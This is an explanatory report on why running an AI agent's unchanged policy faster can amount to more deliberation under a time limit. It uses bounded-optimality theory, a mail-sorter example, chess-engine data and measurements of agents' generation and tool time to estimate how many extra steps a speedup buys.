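# When faster execution of a fixed policy turns into more deliberation

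## Speed, thinking time and the agent loop

An AI system's speed is the rate at which it produces results, and for many systems it doesn't affect what those results are. For example, an image classifier assigns each photograph a label such as "cat" or "dog". On a chip that runs twice as fast, it assigns the same label in half the time.

A coding agent is a more complicated case. It edits files, runs the project's tests, reads the errors and tries again. Suppose it has one hour to fix a bug, and each attempt takes four minutes of writing by the model and one minute of testing. It gets twelve attempts. If the model writes twice as fast but its training, its instructions and the testing time stay the same, each attempt takes three minutes and the agent gets twenty. If the fifteenth attempt would be the first to fix the bug, only the faster agent reaches it within the hour.

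Developers usually give a system more room to think through inference-time scaling, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a system's capabilities with extra computing resources while it runs, rather than during training. In practice this has often meant letting a model write out more reasoning before it answers. The agent with twenty attempts got what looks like much the same benefit from a faster server. Judging whether the two are really alike takes some care, because "fast", "thinking" and "the same agent" are all loose terms.

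### What is inside an agent

The model in a coding agent is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and these don't change in ordinary use. The model processes text as tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that are typically short words or pieces of words. It generates tokens one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so it cannot write the end of an argument before the middle. Thinking takes time because the model's reasoning is largely text, which it generates at a limited number of tokens per second.

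The number of tokens a model can generate per second depends on the machine. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) calculates that for a model with 70 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, this reading alone takes about 21 milliseconds, which caps one stream of text at 48 tokens per second. Chips that hold the weights in on-chip memory avoid most of this limit. For models of about that size, the paper lists roughly 30 to 200 tokens per second from providers that use graphics processors, and 2,100 on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. The Cerebras figure is the company's own and the measurements followed no common protocol, so the ratio is rough, but a tenfold gap between machines is clearly possible.

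A model by itself only turns text into more text. As Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, it has no memory from one call to the next and no way to act. An agent is a model wrapped in a loop, and the code that runs the loop is the harness. The harness builds the model's input, controls what information goes into it, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Some researchers prefer the term "scaffold". *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two terms interchangeably for everything in an agent that is fixed code and not model output: the standing instructions, the code that routes tool calls, and the code that extracts a final answer.

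*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model then generates reasoning tokens and a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model generates its next move with the README now in its prompt. The loop can continue for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

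A step is one pass through this loop. It consists of generation time, g, while the harness waits for the model, and environment time, e, while it waits for a tool or the outside world. In the bug-fixing example, if each attempt is a single step, g is four minutes and e is one minute. Real steps are often much shorter. The three Qwen models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested took six or seven steps a minute, though a step in their tasks could range from a quick look at a file to training a specialist model.

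### Same policy, different speed

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. In this report, a fixed policy means the same model weights, prompts and harness code, run at any speed. What the agent has accomplished by minute forty may well differ between a fast machine and a slow one, but the policy is still the same. This definition excludes agents that update their weights as they work and harnesses that rewrite their own instructions.

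A speedup is the factor s by which the model's own generation becomes faster, with its outputs otherwise unchanged. This definition excludes several popular ways of making a model faster. Storing the weights at lower precision saves memory and time, but van Duijn and colleagues warn that it in principle reduces performance. Replacing the model with a smaller one is an even bigger change. The smaller model may fit more steps into an hour, but comparing it with the original mixes differences in speed with differences in ability.

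Some changes do make a fixed policy run faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Van Duijn and colleagues put the speedup at up to two or three times, with no loss of the large model's quality. According to *Fast mode*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the setting runs the same model in a faster configuration, at a premium price and with no change to its capabilities, and produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. The speedup applies to the output rate and not to the wait before the first token, so a step in which the model reads a long file and writes a one-line command will gain less than the quoted figure.

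Wiedmann and colleagues limited their agents by time because a step limit would have counted a quick look the same as a training run. Each agent had 5, 10 or 20 minutes per run and received no score if it had not submitted an answer by then. Such a limit is a wall-clock window, the real time T an agent has before somebody stops it or its answer stops counting.

### Three meanings of "faster"

The classifier at the start was faster in the most familiar sense. It gave the same answer sooner, with the same amount of computation. A chatbot that writes the same reply in five seconds instead of ten is faster in this sense too. If nobody has set a deadline, the only effect is that the user waits less.

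Operators of large systems often use "speed" to mean more answers per hour across many tasks. A provider can multiply this total without any single user's text appearing sooner. Reading the weights out of memory is slow, so the provider processes many users' requests together, as a batch, and each reading of the weights yields a token for every user. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) analyzes the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short inputs. Up to a certain batch size, extra requests delay no one, because the chip would have spent that time on memory anyway. Beyond that size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and every user's tokens arrive more slowly, with no further saving in cost per token. Ali and colleagues point out that each step an agent takes depends on the one before it, so the techniques that raise the number of simultaneous requests "do nothing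 for an individual sequential trajectory".

Only the remaining sense is at issue: more steps on one task before a deadline. It requires that a single stream of tokens speed up, and that something cut the work off. A server that handles twice as many customers at the old pace gives the bug-fixing agent its usual twelve attempts. (One could use the spare capacity to run two copies of the agent side by side and keep the better result. That is also a way to spend more computation on a task, but neither copy can learn from the other's errors unless somebody builds a channel between them, whereas the thirteenth attempt in a single loop can draw on the previous twelve.)

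### The claim

Deliberation is computation used to choose or check an action, rather than to carry out the task. For example, an agent deliberates when it compares two possible repairs or runs the tests on one, but not when it renames a thousand files according to a settled plan. A reasoning budget is the amount of deliberation, measured in tokens or steps, that an agent can do before it must commit to an action.

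With the policy and the time window T held fixed, a speedup can act like a larger reasoning budget, because by time T the faster agent may have done deliberation that would have taken the slower agent longer than T. In the limiting case where tools and the environment take no time, one hour at s times the original speed is equivalent to s hours at the original speed.

Textbooks already cover the text-only case. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the faster a model produces tokens, the more reasoning it can do in the same amount of time. Agents complicate this because they spend a good part of their time on things other than producing tokens. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model calls tools, the length of its text no longer indicates how long a task will take, since a short line of reasoning with a slow tool can take longer than a long one with a quick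 tool. They propose measuring an agent's thinking allowance in wall-clock time instead. Under that measure, speed determines how much thinking fits in a given allowance, rather than only how soon the answer arrives. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise observe that a faster model gets more done within their time limits.

Product documentation tends to treat speed and thinking separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes the speed setting, which controls how quickly the model produces tokens, from the "effort level", which controls how many tokens it uses on a response. That separation is right for a single response. But when an agent works in a loop against a deadline, increasing its speed can have some of the effects people expect from increasing its effort level.

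The claim applies only to time limits. If the limit is a number of steps or tokens, a speedup only shortens the wait. If the bug-fixing agent gets twelve attempts instead of an hour, it finishes in 36 minutes at the higher speed and 60 at the lower one, with the same chance of success. (Individual runs may differ because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, but so may two runs at the same speed.) A speedup also doesn't improve any single step. Anthropic's assurance that fast mode leaves capabilities unchanged is about the model, so it is compatible with the whole agent loop achieving more per hour.

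The claim uses "can" because the effect depends on three conditions. The first is that the model takes up a large share of each step's time. A speedup shortens g but not e, so an agent that spends most of its hour waiting for a compiler gains little. This is common. In the runs that Wiedmann and colleagues timed, tools took more than half of the clock time for every model.

The agent also has to use the time it saves, and whether it does depends on the stopping rule, meaning whatever ends the loop. In the Codex loop that Bolin describes, a turn ends when the model writes a closing message, regardless of how much time has passed. An agent that ends its turn after twenty minutes of an allotted hour would, at a higher speed, end it sooner with the same work done. A cap on the number of steps has the same effect. The agent takes extra steps only if it would otherwise have run out of time, or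 if the harness or the model takes the remaining time into account.

The extra steps also have to improve the result. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents can optimize the software that runs language models, gave three Claude models windows of one, two, four and eight hours and changed nothing else. The stronger models improved at first, but their gains leveled off and then slightly reversed at the longest windows, partly because more of the long runs ended in a failed or invalid submission. The paper suggests that extra time also gives agents more chances to make brittle late changes or overwrite a working configuration. Like a speedup, a longer window lets an unchanged policy take more steps, and in this case the extra steps soon stopped improving the result.

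## Why the same program behaves differently on a faster machine

Given the same policy and the same hour to work, the bug-fixing agent can deliver a working repair on a fast server and a broken one on a slow server. It seems natural to call this one agent run at two speeds, but also to call it two agents, if an agent is defined by what it does. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives definitions under which both descriptions are true. The definitions were written with much simpler systems than language models in mind, but they require only a program, a computer and a world in which time passes regardless of how fast the program runs.

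### Program, machine and behavior

The agent program is the code, and the agent function is the behavior that results from running it. Time advances in ticks, and at each tick the function maps everything the agent has observed so far to an action. That action can be null, meaning the agent does nothing, for example because its program is still computing what to do.

A machine M determines which agent function a program l produces. At each tick, M takes the program, its internal state and the newest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. Running l on M yields an agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). If l needs 1,000 instructions to choose a chess move, a machine that executes 100 instructions per tick produces nine null actions and then a move, while one that executes 200 produces four null actions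 and then a move. The same program therefore yields different agent functions on the two machines, even if it chooses the same move on both.

A machine M also limits which behaviors are possible. Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that some program can produce on M. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a function counts as computable if a program eventually reaches the right output, however long it takes. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but in a tournament it would run out of time long before choosing one. A faster machine enlarges the feasible set. If its programs can pause, every function in the original set also remains feasible, because the faster machine can imitate the slower one.

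For a language-model agent, the program l consists of the weights, the prompts and the harness code, and the machine M is the chip together with the software that runs the model on it. Speculative decoding is part of M, while an instruction to reason for longer is part of l. Fixing the policy therefore means fixing l, but the agent function can still change because it also depends on M.

People who disagree about whether a faster agent has "the same policy" often mean different things by "policy". In a game that waits for each move, a policy can simply map positions to moves, without specifying how long each choice takes. A faster machine doesn't change that mapping. If timing counts as part of the behavior, as it does for Agent(l, M), then the policy has changed. Either usage is fine, but having the same policy in the first sense doesn't imply the same performance under a deadline.

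Even the step-by-step mapping can receive different inputs at different speeds. If the harness puts the current time in the prompt, the prompt at the tenth step will contain an earlier time on a fast server than on a slow one. The model may then generate different text, even though the mapping hasn't changed.

### A mail sorter at two speeds

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with an automated mail sorter that scans the address on each letter and routes the letter to a bin. It must route each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. The program is a sequence of decision rules, each with a running time and a quality, which for the sorter is the probability of picking the right bin. When time runs out, the machine follows the best rule that has finished.

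Their smallest numerical example has three rules, which one can picture as recognizers of increasing accuracy. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The rules run in order and finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the third never finishes in time. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The program's value is the sum, 0.25.

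The paper's own calculation for this sequence ends there. The figures below are not in the paper; they come from applying its rules to a machine twice as fast. The rules now finish after 1, 3.5 and 7 seconds, and the value is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.435.

No rule has become more accurate. The improvement comes from which rule is in force when the deadline arrives:

| Deadline falls at | Best finished rule, original machine | Best finished rule, double speed |
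|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | none | none |
| 1 to 2 s | none | first |
| 2 to 3.5 s | first | first |
| 3.5 to 7 s | first | second |
| 7 to 10 s | second | third |

For three letters in four, the faster sorter acts on a better rule than the slower one would have.

Now keep the old machine and slow the world to half speed, so that the deadline falls anywhere between 0 and 20 seconds. The rules finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds as before, and the value is 5/20 × 0.2 + 7/20 × 0.5 + 6/20 × 0.7, which is again 0.435. The match is exact for a simple reason. Let Q(t) be the quality of the best rule finished by time t on the original machine. At s times the speed, the quality at time t is Q(st). Averaging Q(st) over deadlines from 0 to 10 seconds gives the same number as averaging Q(t) over deadlines from 0 to 10s seconds. For each letter, then, a speedup of s is worth exactly as much as s times the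 time to deliberate. (The owner of the sorter would still prefer the faster machine, because the slowed-down world delivers half as many letters per day.)

An agent with only the first rule gains much less from the same hardware, because its program has nothing further to compute and it only reacts sooner. Its value rises from 0.16 to 0.18, entirely because it now has an answer for deadlines between 1 and 2 seconds, where it previously had none. At ten times the original speed its value reaches 0.196, and it cannot exceed 0.2 at any speed. The three-rule program reaches 0.647 at ten times the original speed and approaches 0.7 as speed increases further.

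### Anytime algorithms

The three-rule program uses speed well because it has an answer early and a better one later. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) named such procedures anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve in a regular way as it runs. Suspending and resuming it should also add little overhead.

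Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it appears and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies from object to object, and the belt may speed up or slow down.

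Dean and Boddy compare the performance profiles of anytime algorithms with those of one-shot procedures, which output the null reaction until they finish and then give their only answer. In Russell and Subramanian's version, the Q(t) used above, the profile gives the quality of the action the agent would take if interrupted at time t. A one-shot procedure's profile is a single jump, while an anytime algorithm's typically climbs quickly and then flattens.

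Speeding up a program by a factor of s compresses its performance profile Q along the time axis, so with a known deadline T the gain is Q(sT) − Q(T). A one-shot procedure that needs 7 seconds but has only 6 produces no answer. Doubling its speed lets it finish, and any further speedup adds nothing. With an anytime algorithm, the gain depends on how steeply the profile still rises after T. In their simulations of the sorter, Russell and Subramanian assume that a recognizer's accuracy grows with its running time t, in seconds, as 1 − e^(−0.9t). With that profile, doubling an anytime procedure's speed raises accuracy from 59% to 83% if the deadline is one second, but only from 97% to just under 100% if it is four seconds.

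In Russell and Subramanian's model, the profile cannot fall because the machine keeps the best result so far and knows each rule's quality in advance. The profile can fall for an agent that overwrites a working repair with a worse one.

Larger systems often combine several procedures of this type. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the resulting control problems. The controller has to decide how much time each component gets, and a poor division can waste much of the extra computation a faster machine provides.

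### Why "let it run longer" is a different change

In ordinary complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with the size of a problem, making a machine k times faster is equivalent to giving the program k times as long to run, because the program stops when its one job is done. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote why the two differ once the value of an action depends on when it happens. The programs they study control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the result, so allowing them more time has no effect if they had already chosen to stop.

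Now suppose the three rules have no deadline, but each second of delay subtracts 0.12 from the value of the result, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. A program estimates the net value of each rule and runs one only if that value is positive. On the original machine, the third rule is worth 0.70 but takes 7 seconds, which subtracts 7 × 0.12 = 0.84. The other two rules also have negative net values, so the program runs nothing. Allowing it twice as much time changes nothing, because it had no deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the delay for the third rule subtracts only 0.42, leaving a net value of 0.28, so the same program runs it.

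Slowing the entire environment would have the same result, because it would halve the penalty for each second. Russell and Subramanian call that a less realistic version of a faster machine. Everything outside the agent has to slow down, including a coding agent's compiler, which does not speed up with the model. Extending an agent's time limit in an evaluation therefore resembles a speedup only if the limit was what stopped the agent and nothing else in its environment depends on time.

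### The best program depends on the machine

Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal on a machine if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected value there. The definition mentions the machine for good reason. Here are the values of every sensible ordering of the three rules, again calculated from the paper's formula, with the deadline falling anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds:

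| Rules in the program | Original machine | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| First, second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| First, third | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Second, third | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.435 |

On the original machine, the full sequence ties for best. At double speed it no longer does, because it spends 3.5 seconds on the two weaker rules before starting the strongest. Going straight to the third rule, a poor choice on the original machine, becomes one of the best. Running the second rule and then the third is among the best programs at both speeds, but there won't always be a program that does well at both.

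An agent harness tuned on a slow server may start with quick checks that a fast server makes unnecessary. An experiment that speeds up the harness without changing its policy then understates how much the speed would help someone free to rewrite the program. In the sorter, the difference is small, 0.435 with the fixed policy against 0.455 with a rewritten one.

Strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve for complicated programs, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that l on kM, a machine k times faster than M, does at least as well as any program does on M. (The worst-case version requires this only for environments above some level of complexity, hence "asymptotic".) The constant has to stay the same as environments become more complex, so a program fails if the speedup it needs keeps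 growing without limit, for example from ten times on small problems to a thousand times on large ones.

The factor k measures a program's shortcomings by how much faster a machine would have to be to make up for them. Extra speed can compensate for an inefficient program, but not for one that lacks the necessary computation. The program that runs only the third rule scores 0.21 on the original machine, compared with a best possible score of 0.25, and a machine about 9% faster closes the gap. No k is large enough for the program that runs only the first rule, because its score never exceeds 0.2.

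Speed can also make up for not knowing the deadline. A method that Russell and Zilberstein published in 1991 runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules, it does nothing, then runs the first rule twice, then the third. This is wasteful on the original machine, where the third rule finishes after 11 seconds and the value is only 0.16. On a machine four times faster, the third rule finishes after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment the series has an answer at least as good as the best program's on the original machine. A factor of four is enough in general if each program in the series is optimal for its own deadline. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing later showed that no such schedule on a single processor can guarantee a smaller factor.

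It is less clear how often a designer should have to rethink a program as machines improve. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs stay good over fairly wide ranges of speed, except on machines so small that a minor change in speed alters the best design, or so powerful that they can compute ideal decisions in time. They offer no proof, and whether this holds for language-model agents remains an empirical question.

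### Chess engines

Chess programs have provided a practical test of these ideas for about half a century. An engine chooses a move by examining possible continuations to some depth, measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Many engines search to a shallow depth first, then repeat the search one ply deeper, and so on until they have to move, which makes them anytime algorithms. Under a tournament clock, unchanged code on a faster processor searches further before it has to move.

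In the 1970s, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, a dedicated chess computer. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it went from searching 200 positions per second in software alone to about 160,000 with special-purpose circuits. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes its approach as searching all positions to a certain depth within a player's allotted time, instead of imitating human thinking. *a short history of computer chess* estimates that searching one ply deeper required about five times the speed, so an 800-fold speedup would add about four plies. The comparison is imperfect because the designers changed the program as well as the hardware.

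In the late 1970s, Thompson isolated the value of depth more carefully by having Belle play twenty-game matches against an identical copy that searched one ply deeper. Such results are usually expressed in Elo rating points, where a 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 64%. Monty Newborn, another computer-chess researcher, had suggested that doubling a brute-force program's speed adds 100 points. If an extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, that comes to about 250 points per ply. Thompson's measurements agreed with this for searches of four to six plies. Beyond that, strength kept rising, but by less than Newborn's rule predicted.

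The rating points gained from an extra ply and the time needed to search it have both changed since then. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked on a programmers' forum whether Thompson's figures still held. The answer was that a ply had become worth more like 50 points, but often took less than a doubling of time. Newer engines spend little effort on unpromising moves, so each ply takes less time but is less thorough.

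Andreas Strangmüller measured how search depth increased with time per move in 2016, using the engine Komodo 9.3. The results in *Doubling of time control* cover 3,000 games at each setting. When the average time per move rose from about 25 to 50 seconds, the average depth rose from 28.0 to 29.9 plies. Each additional ply multiplied the time by about 1.4, compared with about five for Belle's generation.

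Strangmüller doubled the time rather than the processor speed, but the two changes are nearly interchangeable in this experiment because, as the Chessprogramming wiki notes, the engines did not compute during the opponent's turn. If they had, a player's extra minutes would also have given the opponent more time to compute. JayRod makes this point about extra time and a faster processor in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. More generally, extra time and extra speed have different effects when the world keeps changing while a program computes.

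The best direct evidence on speed comes from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. According to its documentation, the same version plays more strongly when it can search more positions per second. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a collection of the project's test data, reports that a 1% speedup adds about 2.1 Elo points in short games and 1.4 in longer ones, so extra speed helps less when the engine already has more time.

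An example from the same collection shows how the type of limit matters. One setting makes Stockfish work out the two best lines of play instead of one. With the search depth fixed at 18 plies, the setting gained 46 points, but under a clock of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it lost 97. The extra computation doesn't affect the depth of the search when depth is fixed, but under a clock it uses time the engine would otherwise spend searching deeper.

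Doubling the speed of the strongest engines clearly helps them less than it used to, but the size of the gain today is uncertain. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, estimates the gain at about 70 Elo points in the past and almost nothing now. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a copy of Stockfish with half the time finished only 14 points behind. That match lasted just 100 games, and Stockfish's developers recommend tens of thousands for differences of this size, so the result is weak evidence.

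The Computer Chess Index (2026) provides similar evidence. Stockfish 10, from 2018, is rated 264 points higher in very long games than in short ones. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the gap is 112 points. The ratings for short and long games may not share a zero point, but that would shift both gaps equally, so it can't explain why the gap shrank. A reply to Blass in the same thread offers a plausible reason. An engine that already plays nearly perfectly has few mistakes to correct, and more time helps only when it leads the engine to switch to a better move, which happens less often as the search gets longer.

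### Is this only a relabelling?

A skeptic can accept all the arithmetic and still object that "more deliberation" is an inflated way to say that the same results arrive sooner. The third rule was in the sorter's program from the start, with a quality of 0.7, and the faster machine did not improve it. Similarly, a faster server does not improve any single step of a coding agent.

But a deadline turns a difference in timing into a difference in action. If the next letter arrives after 8 seconds, the slow sorter routes the current one by its second rule and the fast sorter by its third. The slow machine would have computed the third rule's result by the fourteenth second, but by then the letter is in a bin. Russell and Subramanian also begin their account of agents with action: "What counts in the first instance is what it does".

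The objection would also rule out too much. When a developer lets a model write 20,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 5,000, the weights stay the same and the model gets no better at producing any single token. It gets further in its reasoning before it has to answer, and most people would readily call that more thinking. If they are right, getting further because the tokens came faster is also more thinking, provided that the extra tokens go into choosing or checking the action.

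The skeptic is right about cases without a deadline, in which both sorters eventually follow the third rule, and right that a speedup is not an improvement in the model. A fair test of which of two models reasons better gives them equal numbers of tokens or steps, or runs them at equal speed. A contest with a shared time limit compares combinations of program and machine, Agent(l, M), so a model may win because its chip is faster.

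## How many extra steps a speedup buys

The mail sorter ran its rules one after another on a single machine, so doubling the machine's speed halved the time for everything the sorter did. Speeding up a coding agent shortens only part of each step.

If a step takes g seconds of generation time and e seconds of environment time at the original speed, it takes g/s + e seconds at s times that speed. The number of steps that fit into a window T is therefore

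N = T / (g/s + e).

An agent that spends 60 seconds generating and 40 seconds using tools on each step completes 36 steps in an hour. It completes about 51 if generation is twice as fast and about 78 if generation is ten times as fast. It can never complete more than 90, because the tools alone take 40 seconds per step.

The ceiling is (g + e)/e times the original 36 steps, or 2.5 times as many. The agent gets half of the possible extra steps at a speedup of 2 + g/e, which is 3.5 here. Increasing the speedup beyond tenfold adds at most 12 more steps.

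The ceiling is a form of Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about how much a program gains from extra processors. According to *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026), if a fraction p of a task can run in parallel, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) as the number of processors grows, because the rest of the task takes just as long. For the agent, p is the share of each step's time that the model spends generating. With p = 0.6, the limit is again 2.5. The law usually describes how much sooner a fixed job ends. Here each step is a fixed job, so the number of steps that fit in the window grows by the same factor as the speedup.

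The maximum number of steps, T/e, is the same whatever the agent's starting speed, so an agent that starts faster can multiply its steps by less. An agent that already runs at double speed can take at most 1.75 times as many steps, which brings it to the same maximum of 90.

### Why doubling the window does more

The same agent completes 72 steps in two hours at its original speed, compared with 51 in one hour at double speed, because the longer window also gives the tools more time. The model would have to run six times as fast for the agent to complete 72 steps in one hour. In three hours at its original speed, the agent completes 108 steps, which no increase in the model's speed can match within an hour.

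Doubling the speed helps about as much as extending the window from 60 minutes to 86. Long tool calls widen the gap between doubling the speed and doubling the window. An agent with one hour cannot finish a task that requires a 70-minute training run, however fast its model is, but an agent with two hours can.

Experiments that only extend the time limit therefore overstate what faster generation would deliver. When *InferenceBench* doubled its agents' windows, for instance, their tools got twice as long too. An experimenter who has measured g and e can correct for this. Multiplying the window by w allows as many steps as a speedup of

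s = g / ((g + e)/w − e),

provided that w is below the ceiling (g + e)/e. In the example, a window 1.5 times as long corresponds to a speedup of 2.25, and one twice as long to a speedup of 6. The correction covers only the number of steps. It can't account for a tool call that fits into one window and not the other.

### Small models, large models and slow tools

Ma and colleagues use the same split between generation time and tool time. They add up both over all steps and define m as the ratio of tool time to generation time within a step. In their notation, the ceiling for a typical step is 1 + 1/m.

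They distinguish three regimes. When tools are much slower than the model, the number of steps is roughly the time budget divided by the tool time, so generation speed hardly matters and the agent does best by making each action as useful as possible. When the model is much slower than the tools, elapsed time is nearly proportional to the number of tokens, so a speedup of s allows almost s times as many steps. In between, both times matter, and the agent can't plan precisely because m changes unpredictably from step to step.

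Ma and colleagues tested how tool delays affect the choice of model using four text adventure games, Zork1, Advent, Enchanter and Detective. The player types commands and earns points for progress. The games respond almost instantly, so the experimenters could add whatever delay they wanted. Six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, played with no added delay and with delays of about 2, 10 and 50 seconds per tool call. All six had the same preliminary fine-tuning and ran on the same hardware.

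With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest on Detective, ahead of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the other games, the largest model had no significant advantage. With the 50-second delay, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best in every game. The three smallest models trailed the larger ones at every delay, even though they were faster.

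The delay matters so much because the step-count formula adds it to the time for every move, whichever model is used. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model takes 1 second per move and a large one takes 4. With no delay, the small model makes four times as many moves in the same time. With a 50-second delay per move, its moves take 51 seconds and the large model's take 54, so it makes only about 6% more.

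This is indirect evidence about speedups, because the models have different weights. The 8-billion-parameter model's win on Detective suggests that extra moves were valuable enough there to make up for weaker play, but it doesn't show how much the 32-billion-parameter model would have gained from running faster. A direct test would run one model at several speeds. Ma and colleagues already built the mechanism for this while training a model to take elapsed time into account. They multiplied the model's generation time by a coefficient and left the tool time unchanged, which is exactly g/s + e.

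In Wiedmann and colleagues' comparison, the smallest Qwen model generated tokens about 80% faster than the largest (127 per second against 70). It took only 18% more steps per minute (7.2 against 6.1), because tools took up more than half of the time for both.

### Ceilings for real agents

An existing agent's ceiling depends only on the share of its time that goes to things other than generation. If tools take half the time, the ceiling is 2.

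In the runs that Wiedmann and colleagues timed, tool execution took 54% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, so an infinitely fast model would have allowed about 1.4 to 1.9 times as many steps in the same time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model. There, an infinitely fast model would have allowed about 1.9 to 4.2 times as many steps.

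The difference makes sense given the tasks and settings. Wiedmann and colleagues had their agents run and sometimes train specialist scientific models, and a typical step needed less than 5 seconds of generation. Li and colleagues ran their models at a very high reasoning setting, and their average step latency ranged from 23 to 141 seconds. When a model reasons more in each step, generation takes up a larger share of the time, so speeding it up helps more.

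Other workloads widen the range. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes, tools accounted for about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's reply. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that model inference took 71% to 98% of the run time across its benchmarks. The table applies the formula to all four sets of measurements.

| Source | Time spent on the model | Steps at double speed | Steps at ten times the speed | Ceiling |
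|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | 27–46% | 1.2–1.3× | 1.3–1.7× | 1.4–1.9× |
| *TraceLab* | about 40% | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| Li and colleagues | 48–76% | 1.3–1.6× | 1.8–3.2× | 1.9–4.2× |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 71–98% | 1.6–2.0× | 2.8–8.5× | 3.4–50× |

The ceilings vary enormously, much more than the gains from doubling the speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the number of steps by about 1.2 to 2.0, and by well under 2 for most of these agents.

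An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *TomasuLLM* (2026) studies the opposite improvement, running tools while the model is still generating, and calculates the largest speedup each task could gain from it. For the same agent, the limits are 1.04x for writing a decoder, 1.14x for cloning the chat program Slack and 3.84x for a task called Parameter golf. These limits imply that tools took about 4%, 12% and 74% of the time, so faster generation could speed up the tasks by at most about 25x, 8x and 1.35x.

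The number of extra steps also depends on what the deadline covers. In *TraceLab*, users' thinking time between requests took up 92.3% of total session time, and generation took up 3.3%. If the deadline covers the whole session, including time spent waiting for the user, even an infinitely fast model would raise the number of steps by only about 3%.

### What bends the formula

The formula treats every step as equally long, but tool times vary widely in real runs. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool wait of 1.19 seconds, but one wait in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more. The e in the formula therefore has to be the mean, which a few slow calls can raise far above the median. Using the median would greatly overestimate how much a faster model helps.

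Steps also tend to take longer as a run goes on. Li and colleagues note that each step resends a longer history to the model, which must process it all before responding. Generation also slows as the context, the text the model is working from, grows. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, measured 89 tokens per second from a compressed Qwen model with 4,000 tokens of context and 71 with 64,000.

How much this matters depends on whether the speedup also applies to the part of each step that grows. Suppose each step in the example takes half a second longer than the one before. If the speedup applies to this extra time too, doubling the speed raises the number of steps from 33 to 47, about the same proportional gain as before. If the extra time is spent reading the history and the speedup doesn't reduce it, the number rises only to 44, and the ceiling falls from 90 to 64. The second case is realistic because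 settings such as Anthropic's fast mode mainly speed up output.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their Qwen models a limit of 262,144 tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step would reach that limit after about 130 steps, and a faster agent would get there earlier in the hour. The harness then has to shorten the history or end the run, so the later steps may help less than the formula suggests.

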